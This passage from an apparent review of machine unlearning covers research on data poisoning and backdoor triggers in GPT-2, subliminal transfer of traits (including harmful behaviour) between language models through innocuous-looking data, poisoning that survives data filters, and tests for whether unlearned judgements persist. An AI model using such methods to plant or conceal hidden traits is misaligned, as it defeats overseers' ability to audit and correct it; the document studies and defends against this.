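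The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The attackers picked a trigger, such as the word "Disney", and changed the labels of reviews that contained it. After training, the model gave new reviews containing the trigger the label the attackers had chosen. The model had learned a rule about labels, which resembles an attitude towards Disney, but it could follow that rule without describing the company any differently.

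They also trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One attack made it misclassify particular images, and another lowered its accuracy in general. A further attack, which they used on both models, left almost no visible effect. They added a random noise vector ξ to each poisoned input and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the gradient g of the loss with respect to the clean input and measured

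I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. For a model that has never seen this noise, I averages zero. A higher average means that the poisoned examples still influence the weights, even if no answer reveals it.

In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned, and each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation. None of the eight methods matched retraining across the attacks. Continuing to train on clean data worked well against the general attack on images. The poisoning had lowered accuracy to 81.7%, and ten more rounds of training raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against the hidden noise and the attacks on particular images.

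Success on one task also did not reliably carry over to another. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of some attacks on the image classifier but did not bring a similar improvement in GPT-2. Two other methods, retraining only the last layers and continuing to train with added noise, dealt with the hidden noise when GPT-2 chose between two labels. Neither removed the planted response to the trigger when GPT-2 wrote its answer as text. Most methods also passed a standard membership test, which would have given an auditor false confidence.

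Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so that undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The change may also be perpendicular to any update that clean examples produce, in which case no amount of training on clean data would reverse it. They found support for both ideas, but only in linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model. The second idea can't fully explain the failures, because gradient ascent trains on the poisoned examples themselves and often failed too.

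If news coverage changes a model in the same way, further training on neutral material would leave much of its distrust of Talvik in place. However, attackers often design poisoned data so that a few examples have a strong effect, and reporters don't write articles with that aim.

Newer methods do better on images. Schoepf et al. (2024), in *Potion*, report removing 93.7% of the poison, against 83.4% for SSD, one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and only 40.7% for full retraining. Retraining did badly because in many of the tests the engineers knew only some of the poisoned examples, and the retrained model learned the same behaviour again from the ones left in the data. But *MUBox* (2025) found that success on ResNet-18 varied considerably with the type of attack and the setting, and that one method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of poisoned images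 rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Neither result shows that a newer method can remove a planted response from a language model that writes text.

### Attitudes learned from unrelated data

All these methods need examples of the thing to forget. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) described a case where reading the training data would not reveal any such examples. The paper later appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

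The experiment begins with a "teacher", a model instructed or trained to like owls, for example. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a "student", another copy of the same base model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to that model's weights rather than a hidden message about owls. They also transmitted broadly harmful behaviour in this way. According to Nature Asia, they caution that traits such as favourite animals are simple and that the mechanism remains unclear.

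Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. With Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The table gives the share of replies that mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The share was 8.9% before training.

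| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A tester who used the wrong system prompt would have concluded that the student had no special interest in wolves. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Switching off the added weights at that word alone nearly eliminated the preference. This planted preference was much more localised than toxicity, perhaps because the model acquired it during brief fine-tuning.

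Other studies suggest that subliminal learning is more general than that paper's title implies. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new tasks, though unevenly. For example, summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly but did not transmit a preference for giraffes. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, reproduced part of the mechanism in small image networks without LoRA.

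Xu also found that data can keep influencing a model after training on it stops, through momentum, a running average of recent gradients that training software uses in later updates. Xu copied only the momentum from a run on an owl-loving teacher's numbers into a matched run on neutral numbers. The model's weights and outputs were unchanged at first, but they began to change as training continued on other data. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stored influence raised, lowered or hardly affected the preference for owls, depending on what the model trained on next. An engineer who stops using the articles about Talvik partway through training should therefore discard the saved momentum as well.

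### Choosing a forget set by topic

Suppose a company trains a model on the articles about Talvik, then uses it to write exercises for training a second model with the same base. When Talvik asks for deletion, an engineer searches the second model's training data for his name and the word "bribe" and finds nothing. If distrust of a person can spread between models as a preference for owls does, the second model may still be biased against him. None of these studies tested an attitude towards an individual, so this is only a possibility.

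The retraining standard can handle such a case in principle, because retraining without the exercises would remove whatever they had transmitted. But the content of the exercises does not identify them as part of the forget set, so an engineer would have to select them by origin rather than by topic. Cao and Yang's original idea of a record's "lineage", which covers everything a system has computed from that record, would include them.

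Most of the known remedies work only before or during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a system prompt that mentioned owls during training prevented the student from picking up the preference. A prompt about hating owls also worked, but one about loving birds did not. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, substantially reduced the transfer by penalising changes in the student's behaviour, particularly early in training, though the student also learned somewhat less about the task. Filtering the data is less dependable. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that a related form of poisoning survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example.

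Sometimes there is no text from the teacher to delete. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student on its own answers, with another model as a judge that only gave scores. The judge's trait still passed to the student, and the transfer stopped when they removed the differences between that judge's scores and other judges' scores. A company could trace an attitude acquired this way only if it had kept the scores and a record of which model gave them.

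## Whether judgements outlast the facts behind them

The worry that a model might go on distrusting Oren Talvik after it has lost the bribe rests on three premises:

1. Models store judgements at least partly apart from the facts behind them.
2. Unlearning methods act on the facts that the forget set states.
3. Tests of unlearning ask only for facts.

If all three premises hold, a judgement can survive unlearning without anyone noticing, but they do not establish how often this happens. Each premise has some supporting evidence and faces at least one serious objection.

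### Whether models store judgements separately

In experiments on subliminal learning, a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers that contained no facts about owls. A preference can therefore exist in the weights without any fact to support it.

Research on model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model, provides similar evidence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether an edit also changes what follows from the new fact. For example, after an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods they tested did not make such changes consistently. This suggests that models do not always derive these consequences from the underlying fact, because if they did, editing the fact would have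 changed the consequences too.

Neither case is much like Talvik's, though. The owl preference never depended on facts, so there were no facts to separate it from. Being someone's brother is a fact, which a model can learn from texts that state it, whereas none of the twenty articles states that Talvik deserves distrust. Cohen and colleagues also got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Models can evidently draw conclusions from a fact in the prompt, and they might do the same with a bribe they learned about in training.

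A judgement that seems separate from a fact may also depend on it, if the model still knows the fact and the tester's questions failed to detect this. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about technology, tennis players and actors that never name their subject. Each question gives one of the subject's traits and asks which other trait belongs to it. After NPO with a retain loss, Qwen3-8B's answers to direct questions shared much less wording with the correct ones (the score fell from 0.31 to 0.11). But it still got 65% of the nameless questions right, compared with 100% for the original model, and its written reasoning named the forgotten subject in 92% of cases. Accuracy on a control set also fell, from 100% to 76%, so general damage to the model may explain much of the drop on the nameless questions.

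Suppose a hiring question describes Oren Talvik as a former head of procurement in Marsk but doesn't name him. The model might work out who he is, recall the bribe and advise against hiring him, even though it can't answer "Which company bribed Oren Talvik?" A tester could easily mistake this for distrust that remained after the fact was removed.

### Whether methods act only on stated facts

The loss functions support this premise, because they work on the words or activations of the texts in the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) adds that methods typically train a model to forget a fact in one form, and that the forgetting can fail to carry over to other tasks. A request for a letter of recommendation differs greatly in form from a question about a bribe, so a judgement that appears only in such letters could easily survive unlearning.

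However, unlearning also affects material it did not target. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment that put two questions in one prompt, such as where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*, a book from the forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent answered the ordinary questions correctly on their own, but adding a question about forgotten material interfered with those answers. The researchers concluded that forgotten material acts as a signal that makes the models suppress whatever they would otherwise produce. If Talvik's name had become such a signal, it would hide the distrust without removing it, and a prompt that described him without naming him might avoid the signal.

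In an experiment by Kwon and colleagues, unlearning mainly removed a biased association and spared the features it was meant to remove, which is closer to the opposite of the worry about Talvik. They trained a classifier on data in which most examples fitted an easy shortcut, then applied a standard unlearning method. Among the examples the classifier was supposed to forget, its accuracy rose on those that contradicted the shortcut. The biased attribute also became harder to read from the classifier's internal representations with a linear probe.

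The comparison is limited because the classifier relied mainly on the shortcut for its answers, so a method that targeted those answers was bound to affect the shortcut too. A model can say who bribed Talvik without distrusting him, so unlearning that answer is less likely to weaken the distrust.

### What the tests ask for

This premise has the best support. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) states that researchers evaluate most methods at the level of facts or question–answer pairs. Xu and colleagues' survey also lists several lesser-known benchmarks, such as KnowUnDo, WPU and LUME, which likewise target facts, documents, and people or other entities.

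Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely in *K-Bench*, but still only for facts. They had unlearned models work as agents that could look things up and use tools, and counted a leak if the secret appeared in any of six kinds of output, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and a summary. When the secret was in the weights, none of the twenty published methods they tested demonstrably removed it. But the secrets were items such as a date of birth, so an agent that never mentioned the bribe and always ranked Talvik last among job candidates would pass. ShadowBench is even less likely to detect such a problem, because Maharjan and Liu automatically discarded controversies from the texts they used, and many judgements of people come from controversies.

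Some tests go beyond direct recall. Wei and colleagues counted facts that a model could infer from related ones, and Wu and Lim tested decisions. These exceptions narrow the premise to the claim that tests don't measure attitudes, which is enough for the argument.

Distrust can survive unlearning even if the model doesn't store it separately from the bribe. If unlearning has only hidden the bribe, which may be the more common case, the model can still infer distrust from it. Separate storage would matter most if someone had removed the fact thoroughly and the distrust remained.

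### Direct tests

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's sentiment, trust, ratings or decisions about a person, group or event it has unlearned with those of a retrained reference model.

*Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA* (2024) comes close in its stated aim, which was to make a model that labels texts as positive or negative lose its sentiment bias towards texts containing the word "comedy". The researchers used those texts as the forget set and had a retrained model for comparison. But they measured how accurately the model labelled sentiment, and a model can recognise that a reviewer hated a comedy whatever its own attitude to comedies.

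The closest test of decisions is by Wu and Lim, who compared unlearned and retrained models on messages to a bank. Their results show why a similar test with Talvik would be difficult. When they deleted a random 5% of the training messages, the retrained model typically differed from the original by only 0.035 on their scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.477 when they deleted whole categories. They retrained one model several times on identical data, and for that model the effect of deleting 5% was at most about twice the variation due to chance. If the twenty articles shift a model's rating of Talvik by only a few points, comparing it with a single retrained model could not reliably detect the shift. The effect may be easier to detect in his case, since the articles contain everything the model has read about the bribe and so resemble a whole category more than a random sample.

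The reference model may also have learned more than expected. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model retrained without the documents that annotators had marked as sources for 50 facts. Its accuracy on those facts fell by only nine points, largely because other documents mattered more. A retrained reference might likewise infer the bribe from texts outside the forget set, and rate Talvik as less trustworthy because of it. An unlearned model that matched this reference would then meet the standard.

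According to *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning inevitably shifts how often a model favours a given entity, although neutral data causes much smaller shifts than biased data. A small drop in distrust after unlearning could therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a result of forgetting the articles.

### The bushfire study

Tian and Rizoiu provide the fullest evidence on whether decisions follow facts, but they studied correction and further training, and used no unlearning method. They trained models on false statements and measured what happened as training continued or as they trained the models on the truth.

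In the bushfire study, researchers trained a small language model on the Facebook posts about 183 arrested arsonists, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. (The model appears as Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix.) The 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers trained three models under each condition, and each model answered 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. Two people labelled the answers without knowing how each model had been trained, and they agreed on every claim of arson arrests.

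In a separate test, the question was how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. The correct answer was 24. A fixed rule checked whether each of the 48 replies gave a number above 50 and whether it gave one above 100, which produced 96 decisions.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests (of 36) | Wrong decisions, early in training (of 96) | Wrong decisions, end of training (of 96) |
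|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 | 78 | 86 |
| Corrected posts | 3 | – | 48 |
| Neutral text | 1 | 55 | 68 |

Thirteen of the 15 false claims were in answers to prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave 183. Others gave 133, 13 or 18, so a search of the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims. The three models produced five, two and eight false claims in 12 answers each.

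As training went on, replies giving the exact figure of 183 also fell from 22 to 3 of 48, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models lost the number but kept the gist that it was large.

The rise in wrong decisions is weak support for this, because the models trained on neutral text had a larger rise, from 55 to 68. They had never seen the posts and often replied 133 anyway. The difference at the end of training is better evidence. The models trained on the misleading posts made 86 wrong decisions, and those trained on the corrected posts made 48. The rule also turns a number into a decision mechanically. Fifteen of the 22 early replies of 183 later became 133, which is also above both thresholds, so those decisions stayed wrong whether or not any attitude survived.

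The figure 183 may also still be in the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that models had learned from repeated statements but could no longer give in answer to any test question. The models had kept about 69% of the increase in log probability from learning those facts. Similarly, a model that answers 133 could still give 183 a much higher probability than it did before training on the posts.

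### Whether the arson story is a judgement

The arson story can be checked, so it counts as a second factual claim, a false one that the posts stated outright. In the experiment that varied the number and the wording independently, Tian and Rizoiu found that models learned each part of the story from the words that expressed it. Models claimed arson arrests only if their training passages did, in 58% of answers when the passages gave the number as 24 and 67% when they gave it as 183. Models trained on passages that combined 183 with the correct wording about charges repeated the number in 42% of answers but never claimed arrests.

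Someone who believes the story may still conclude that criminals caused the disaster. A judgement like that would show in what a model adds to the story, such as how much it blames arsonists or what it recommends. Tian and Rizoiu labelled one type of output like this, advice based on an unsupported premise. Neither the arrest wording nor the inflated number made such advice more common.

That result comes closer to testing judgement than the arrest claims do, and it provides no evidence that the false story affected the models' advice. But the test is weak, because in the main study only one answer from the models trained on the misleading posts based advice on invented arrests, and such small numbers could not have revealed a modest effect. A larger model that gives advice more readily would be a better subject, provided that no training passage contained the advice.

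### Correct facts and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu controlled decisions more tightly in *Guess the Capital*. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country and compared them with models trained on true statements instead. When asked directly, the misled models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. But in the game, they picked its card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the other models. For at least the two smallest models, the training text also contained 465 true statements about each capital, which may have kept many decisions correct.

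A model's decisions could change even when it still answered the direct question correctly. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases included 26 of the 63 boards on which it switched from the true card to the false one. Two models trained on the truth differed in this way on only about three boards.

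The researchers then tried two ways of repairing the models. Further training that left out the affected countries did not help. In one study, it raised the number of answers that began with the false capital from 121 to 146 of 165. Training on the true statements restored the facts. In a study where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, models preferred the true capital in 96–100% of comparisons after 2,048 steps of correction. Yet their accuracy in the game averaged 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Models without the false training scored 88.4% after the same correction.

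The details of this result suggest that the models broke down, rather than that a false belief went on steering their decisions after its correction. Before the correction, the misled models had scored 81–94% in the game. Afterwards, they chose the false capital's card on only 25 of 825 boards, when random picks would have chosen it on about 100. Their replies to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. On questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, they were correct 39.1% of the time, against 86.1% for the models without false training, even though the right answer to these questions doesn't depend on which capital the model believes is the real one.

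Training the models on false information and then correcting it therefore ruined an ability, but nothing suggests that a particular judgement survived. Unlearning tests that check only facts could still miss this kind of damage, because these models would have passed them.

The result also comes from only three runs of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of models and kinds of fact. In six, the models could not play the game well enough even before they were trained on false statements. In two others, some models that were never trained on false statements also fell below the required accuracy after correction, so the researchers could not attribute the drop to those statements.

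Models recovered far better when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones. Correction raised their preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and their accuracy in the game was 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before. They did better than the models without false training in some runs and worse in others.

Even so, the false facts continued to affect the corrected models. The true capital's lead in log probability was only about a third as large as in the other models. When a prompt told the corrected models to use the false capital, they chose its card on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models that had never learned it. This is the study's clearest case of something outlasting a successful check of the facts, but it shows the persistence of a false fact rather than a judgement.

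### Associations that weakened in image models

One study did measure associations after unlearning, and it found that the associations tended to weaken. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) used each of three methods to make the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene, one at a time. This produced 900 unlearned models, which generated 360,000 images.

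To measure associations, they adapted the Implicit Association Test to images. A separate network, DINOv2, turned each image into a vector. For each pair of attributes, such as "male" and "politician", the researchers calculated how closely the vectors for the two groups aligned, on average, and called this B. The change after unlearning is

ΔB = B_original − B_unlearned

Associations tended to weaken in all three categories and with all three methods. Stereotypical pairs, such as male and politician, weakened more, and associations involving less famous people changed more than those involving famous people.

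Benitez Pereira and colleagues consider this consistent with general harm to the model's knowledge, including its knowledge of biases. The effect for male and politician was especially strong with SPARE, a method the researchers had set to replace each forgotten person with a child. If that change also made pictures of other people more childlike, the link between men and politics could weaken even if the model were no less biased.

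The comparison was with the original model, so it can't show whether the associations moved towards those of a retrained one. A programming mistake also gave the images of people and scenes different random seeds before and after unlearning, which made the measurements noisier. A link between gender and occupation is not an evaluation such as approval, distrust or blame, and some of that link may reflect how many of the politicians in the sample are men.

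A smaller experiment in the same study may be more useful for thinking about Talvik. Benitez Pereira and colleagues made the generator forget football fields, using different retain sets, and measured how well its other images still matched their descriptions. The score for indoor basketball courts fell by 15.5 points when the retain set had no sports scenes, but by only 0.1 when it had nothing else. This was one scene and one method, but the difference is large. Whether a model still portrays Talvik as untrustworthy could likewise depend heavily on whether the retain set includes other texts about him or about officials like him.

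### Comparing the three hypotheses

If a model infers its judgements from facts each time, its decisions should change when the facts do. They did when the prompt contained the facts. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu gave the correct legal categories to the models trained on misleading posts, and none of the 12 answers then claimed arson arrests. In a pilot with one corrected model from the capitals study, stating the true capital in the prompt raised the number of correct decisions from 43 out of 55 to all 55, whereas an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44.

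Facts in the weights were less closely tied to decisions, as the gap between direct answers and choices in the game shows. Models may therefore infer judgements more reliably from what a prompt tells them than from what they remember. If so, a model that still knew about the bribe could fail to distrust Talvik until a user mentioned it.

The models were trained on explicit statements of both the arson story and its number, so the story outlasting the number shows only that two statements from the same post can fade at different rates. Storing judgements separately from facts would also explain this, but evidence for separate storage would require a judgement that no training text states and a fact that a thorough search of the model can no longer find. The bushfire study had neither, and the capitals study didn't test any judgement of a person or event.

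A shared representation could explain both the weakened associations in image models and the lost shortcut that Kwon and colleagues observed, since in both cases unlearning changed something other than its target. It would also make the outcome depend on the retain set, as the outcome did for football fields. But damage to the whole model would weaken associations too. To show that a shared representation was responsible, a tester would have to find that unlearning changed a model's opinion of Talvik more than its opinion of officials whom the articles never mention.

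The effect was stronger for less famous people, which suggests that a model's judgement of an obscure person may be easier to disturb than its judgement of a celebrity. Talvik would count as obscure, since the training data on him consists of twenty articles, a biography and some council minutes. If the pattern carries over from images to text, unlearning the bribe might accidentally weaken the model's negative judgement of him, while a similar request from a head of state might leave the model's judgement of that leader largely intact.

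## How to verify that harmful information has been removed

If a company tells Oren Talvik that its model has forgotten the bribe, the claim could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not say it | Many sampled answers to ordinary questions | The chatbot |
| Nobody can easily make the model say it | Reworded, translated and repeated questions, automated attacks, and further training if outsiders can get the weights | The chatbot, and sometimes the weights |
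| The model holds no more than one that never saw it | Answer probabilities, probes of the activations and relearning, all compared with a retrained reference | The weights and a reference |
| The model no longer acts on it | Ratings, descriptions and decisions, all compared with a retrained reference | The chatbot and a reference |

To show that the model does not mention the bribe, a tester samples many answers to ordinary questions about Talvik. Even a clean record leaves some doubt. If each answer reveals the bribe with probability p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

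p ≈ 3/n

A model that gives 300 answers without revealing the removed information could still reveal it in up to 1% of answers. If users ask about Talvik 10,000 times a year, that would mean up to 100 leaks. The 1% limit also applies only to questions like the ones the tester asked.

The company's claim that nobody can easily extract the bribe means little unless it specifies who might try and with what resources. A curious employer may spend only ten minutes questioning the model in a chat window, whereas someone who downloads the weights can train it further. The company should report how many prompts, which automated attacks and how many training steps the model withstood. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests give only a lower limit on the worst possible behaviour, because a better attack might still succeed.

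To show that the model retains no more from the articles than a model that never saw them, the tester has to run the same tests, including any relearning, on a reference model retrained without the articles. Taken literally, this claim covers everything the model learned from the articles, including its distrust of Talvik. But testers usually check only for facts, in which case the company can say only that the facts are gone.

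A model can also stop acting on the bribe without forgetting it. If an engineer trained it to rate Talvik like any other official, the bribe would no longer affect its advice, at least until somebody trained it again.

### Harmful facts and harmful judgements

For weapons, the dangerous information is facts and procedures. It hardly matters whether a model sounds enthusiastic or appalled about nerve agents, as long as it can't help anyone make one. Testers should therefore measure what a person could achieve with the model's help. Matching a model retrained without the harmful data is not enough, because the retrained model may be dangerous too. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes. Unlearning the harmless information as well could seriously damage beneficial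 uses.

Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of this danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

In cases of defamation, privacy and propaganda, a model's judgement of a person or group may do the harm. If the report about Talvik's bribe was false, a model that no longer repeats it but still calls him untrustworthy continues to damage his reputation. A model trained on someone's medical records might never state the diagnosis but still rate that person as an unreliable employee. Propaganda may contain few checkable claims, since its purpose is often to make readers fear or despise a group. In all these cases, a list of questions the model can't answer is not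 enough evidence, because the company needs to show that the material no longer affects the model's behaviour.

### Opinions and models in EU law

If a leftover judgement counts as personal data, EU law may give Talvik a right to have it erased. The leading Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) case on whether opinions are personal data is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for a copy of his marked script. The court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data.

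The court reasoned that "any information" about a person includes opinions and assessments, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to that person. The examiner's comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways. They assessed his performance, were meant to record that assessment, and could affect his chances of entering the profession. The comments were also the examiner's personal data, because the same information can relate to more than one person.

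The CJEU was more cautious about what Nowak could do with this right. He could not use it to correct wrong answers, because the purpose of the script was to show what he knew at the time. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner really thought, but not just because Nowak disagreed with them. The court did not rule out a right to have the script and comments erased once nobody could challenge the result. Erasure therefore looks more promising than correction for someone who objects to an opinion. It also suits a language model better, because the model's rating of Talvik is not supposed to record what any examiner really thought.

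The court applied a 1995 directive, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in the same words. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition, but a draft that EU member states discussed in February 2026 dropped the change, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A later judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), is less helpful to Talvik. The CJEU held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them. This protects a columnist who calls Talvik a disgrace, but Talvik himself would have to rely on the reasoning in Nowak's case.

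The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national data-protection authorities coordinate their work, gives them guidance on AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a form that may differ from the original. The opinion also covers inaccurate information about a person that a model has inferred statistically.

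Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the probability that somebody could extract personal data from the weights is "insignificant", and so is the probability of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority should consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so it may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access. It should also check that the model's outputs do not relate to the people in the training data.

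This last condition, read together with Nowak's case, could cover a leftover judgement. If the model advises against hiring Talvik because of the articles, the advice relates to him through both its content and its effect. The model would then fail the test even if it never mentioned the bribe. This is an inference from the two texts, since Nowak's case concerned a paper script and neither text establishes whether distrust stored in a model's weights is personal data.

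The Opinion's examples of attacks to test for include inferring a person's attributes, checking whether someone's data was in the training set, and reconstructing that data. None of them involves asking the model to rate someone or make a decision about them, and the Opinion leaves the GDPR's rules on automated decisions out of its analysis. The EDPB stresses that passing a test shows only that a model resists the attacks the test covered.

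The Opinion does not require removal in the strict sense either. Its examples of safeguards include techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, an authority can order the company to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. When deciding whether such an order is proportionate, the authority may consider that the company could retrain the model.

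### A test of judgements

To test whether a method removes judgements, researchers can use invented officials, as in the proposed relearning experiment, but put them in pairs with similar jobs, careers and biographies. A coin toss decides which official in each pair takes a bribe and which refuses one. The reference model trains only on the biographies, while the original model also trains on news reports about the bribes and then has to unlearn those reports.

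The test has five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, the tester fixes the prompts, the analysis and a margin, which is the largest leftover effect that would still count as a success.
2. The tester searches the unlearned model thoroughly for the bribes. If they are still there, the rest of the test can show whether the model acts on them, but not whether a judgement has outlasted its fact.
3. Both models rate every official's trustworthiness, write letters of recommendation, and choose one official from each pair for a job unrelated to contracts, such as running a library.
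4. People score the letters without knowing which model wrote them or which official took the bribe. The tester replaces the names with codes, and sets aside any letter that mentions a bribe as a leaked fact.
5. The original model goes through the same steps. If it shows no clear distrust of the bribe-takers, the test is too insensitive to reveal what unlearning left behind.

The result for each pair is

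leftover gap = (honest − corrupt, unlearned model) − (honest − corrupt, reference)

where "honest" and "corrupt" stand for the two officials' trust ratings. Suppose the unlearned model rates the honest official at 54 and the corrupt one at 48, while the reference rates them at 55 and 56. The leftover gap is 6 − (−1) = 7 points. Subtracting the reference's gap removes the effect of accidental differences, such as a name that sounds more respectable. Because a coin decided who took the bribe, the reference's gap should average about zero over many pairs.

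The margin should depend on how much a leftover gap affects the model's behavior in practice. Suppose the average gap in the original model is 33 points, and a pilot study finds that gaps below five points rarely change whom the model recommends. A margin of five points is then reasonable, and would allow up to 15% of the original effect to remain.

### How many pairs the test needs

The leftover gap will vary from pair to pair, even if unlearning has worked perfectly. Let s be the standard deviation of this variation and d the average gap that the tester wants to detect. The average over n pairs has a standard error of s/√n, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true value. The number of pairs needed is about

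n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s / d)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. The two sum to 2.8, so with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a five-point gap requires (2.8 · 20/5)² = 11.2², or about 126 pairs.

| Average leftover gap to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 32 |
| 5 points | 126 |
| 2 points | 784 |
| 1 point | 3,136 |

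Choices between two officials provide less information than ratings. If a model without any leftover distrust picks the corrupt official half the time, detecting a drop to 45% takes about 780 pairs, and detecting a drop to 40% takes about 190. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. Asking about the same pair ten times provides less information than asking about ten different pairs, because the answers will tend to agree.

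Suppose the tester uses only 20 pairs. The standard error is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. If the true leftover gap is five points, about four out of five such tests would find no significant difference. Suppose one of them measures an average gap of two points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data, would run from about −7 to 11 points. The company could truthfully report that it found no significant difference, even though a third of the original distrust might remain.

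The leftover gap counts as small enough only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, here between −5 and 5 points. An 80% chance of this requires about 170 pairs if the true gap is zero and about 350 if it is two points. A model can pass even with a detectable gap. For example, with 400 pairs and an average gap of three points, the interval runs from about 1 to just under 5, so some distrust has survived, but less than the limit the tester set in advance.

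Adding more pairs does not remove the effects of chance in training, because all the pairs are tested on the same two models. The tester should therefore repeat the training and unlearning with different random starting points. This matters even more for a real person like Talvik, for whom nobody can create more pairs. Extra prompts only measure the existing models more precisely.

Suppose the average rating of Talvik varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three points, for retrained and unlearned models alike. The difference between one model of each kind then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, however many prompts the tester uses. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require about seven models of each kind. Few companies will retrain a large model seven times for one complaint. They could more realistically test the unlearning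 method on invented officials in a smaller model, then check Talvik's own case for large remaining effects.

### Keeping information out of the model

Verification is easier if a company never trains on the harmful material, or confines it to a part of the model that can be deleted. O'Brien and colleagues tested the first option by filtering the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage of training.

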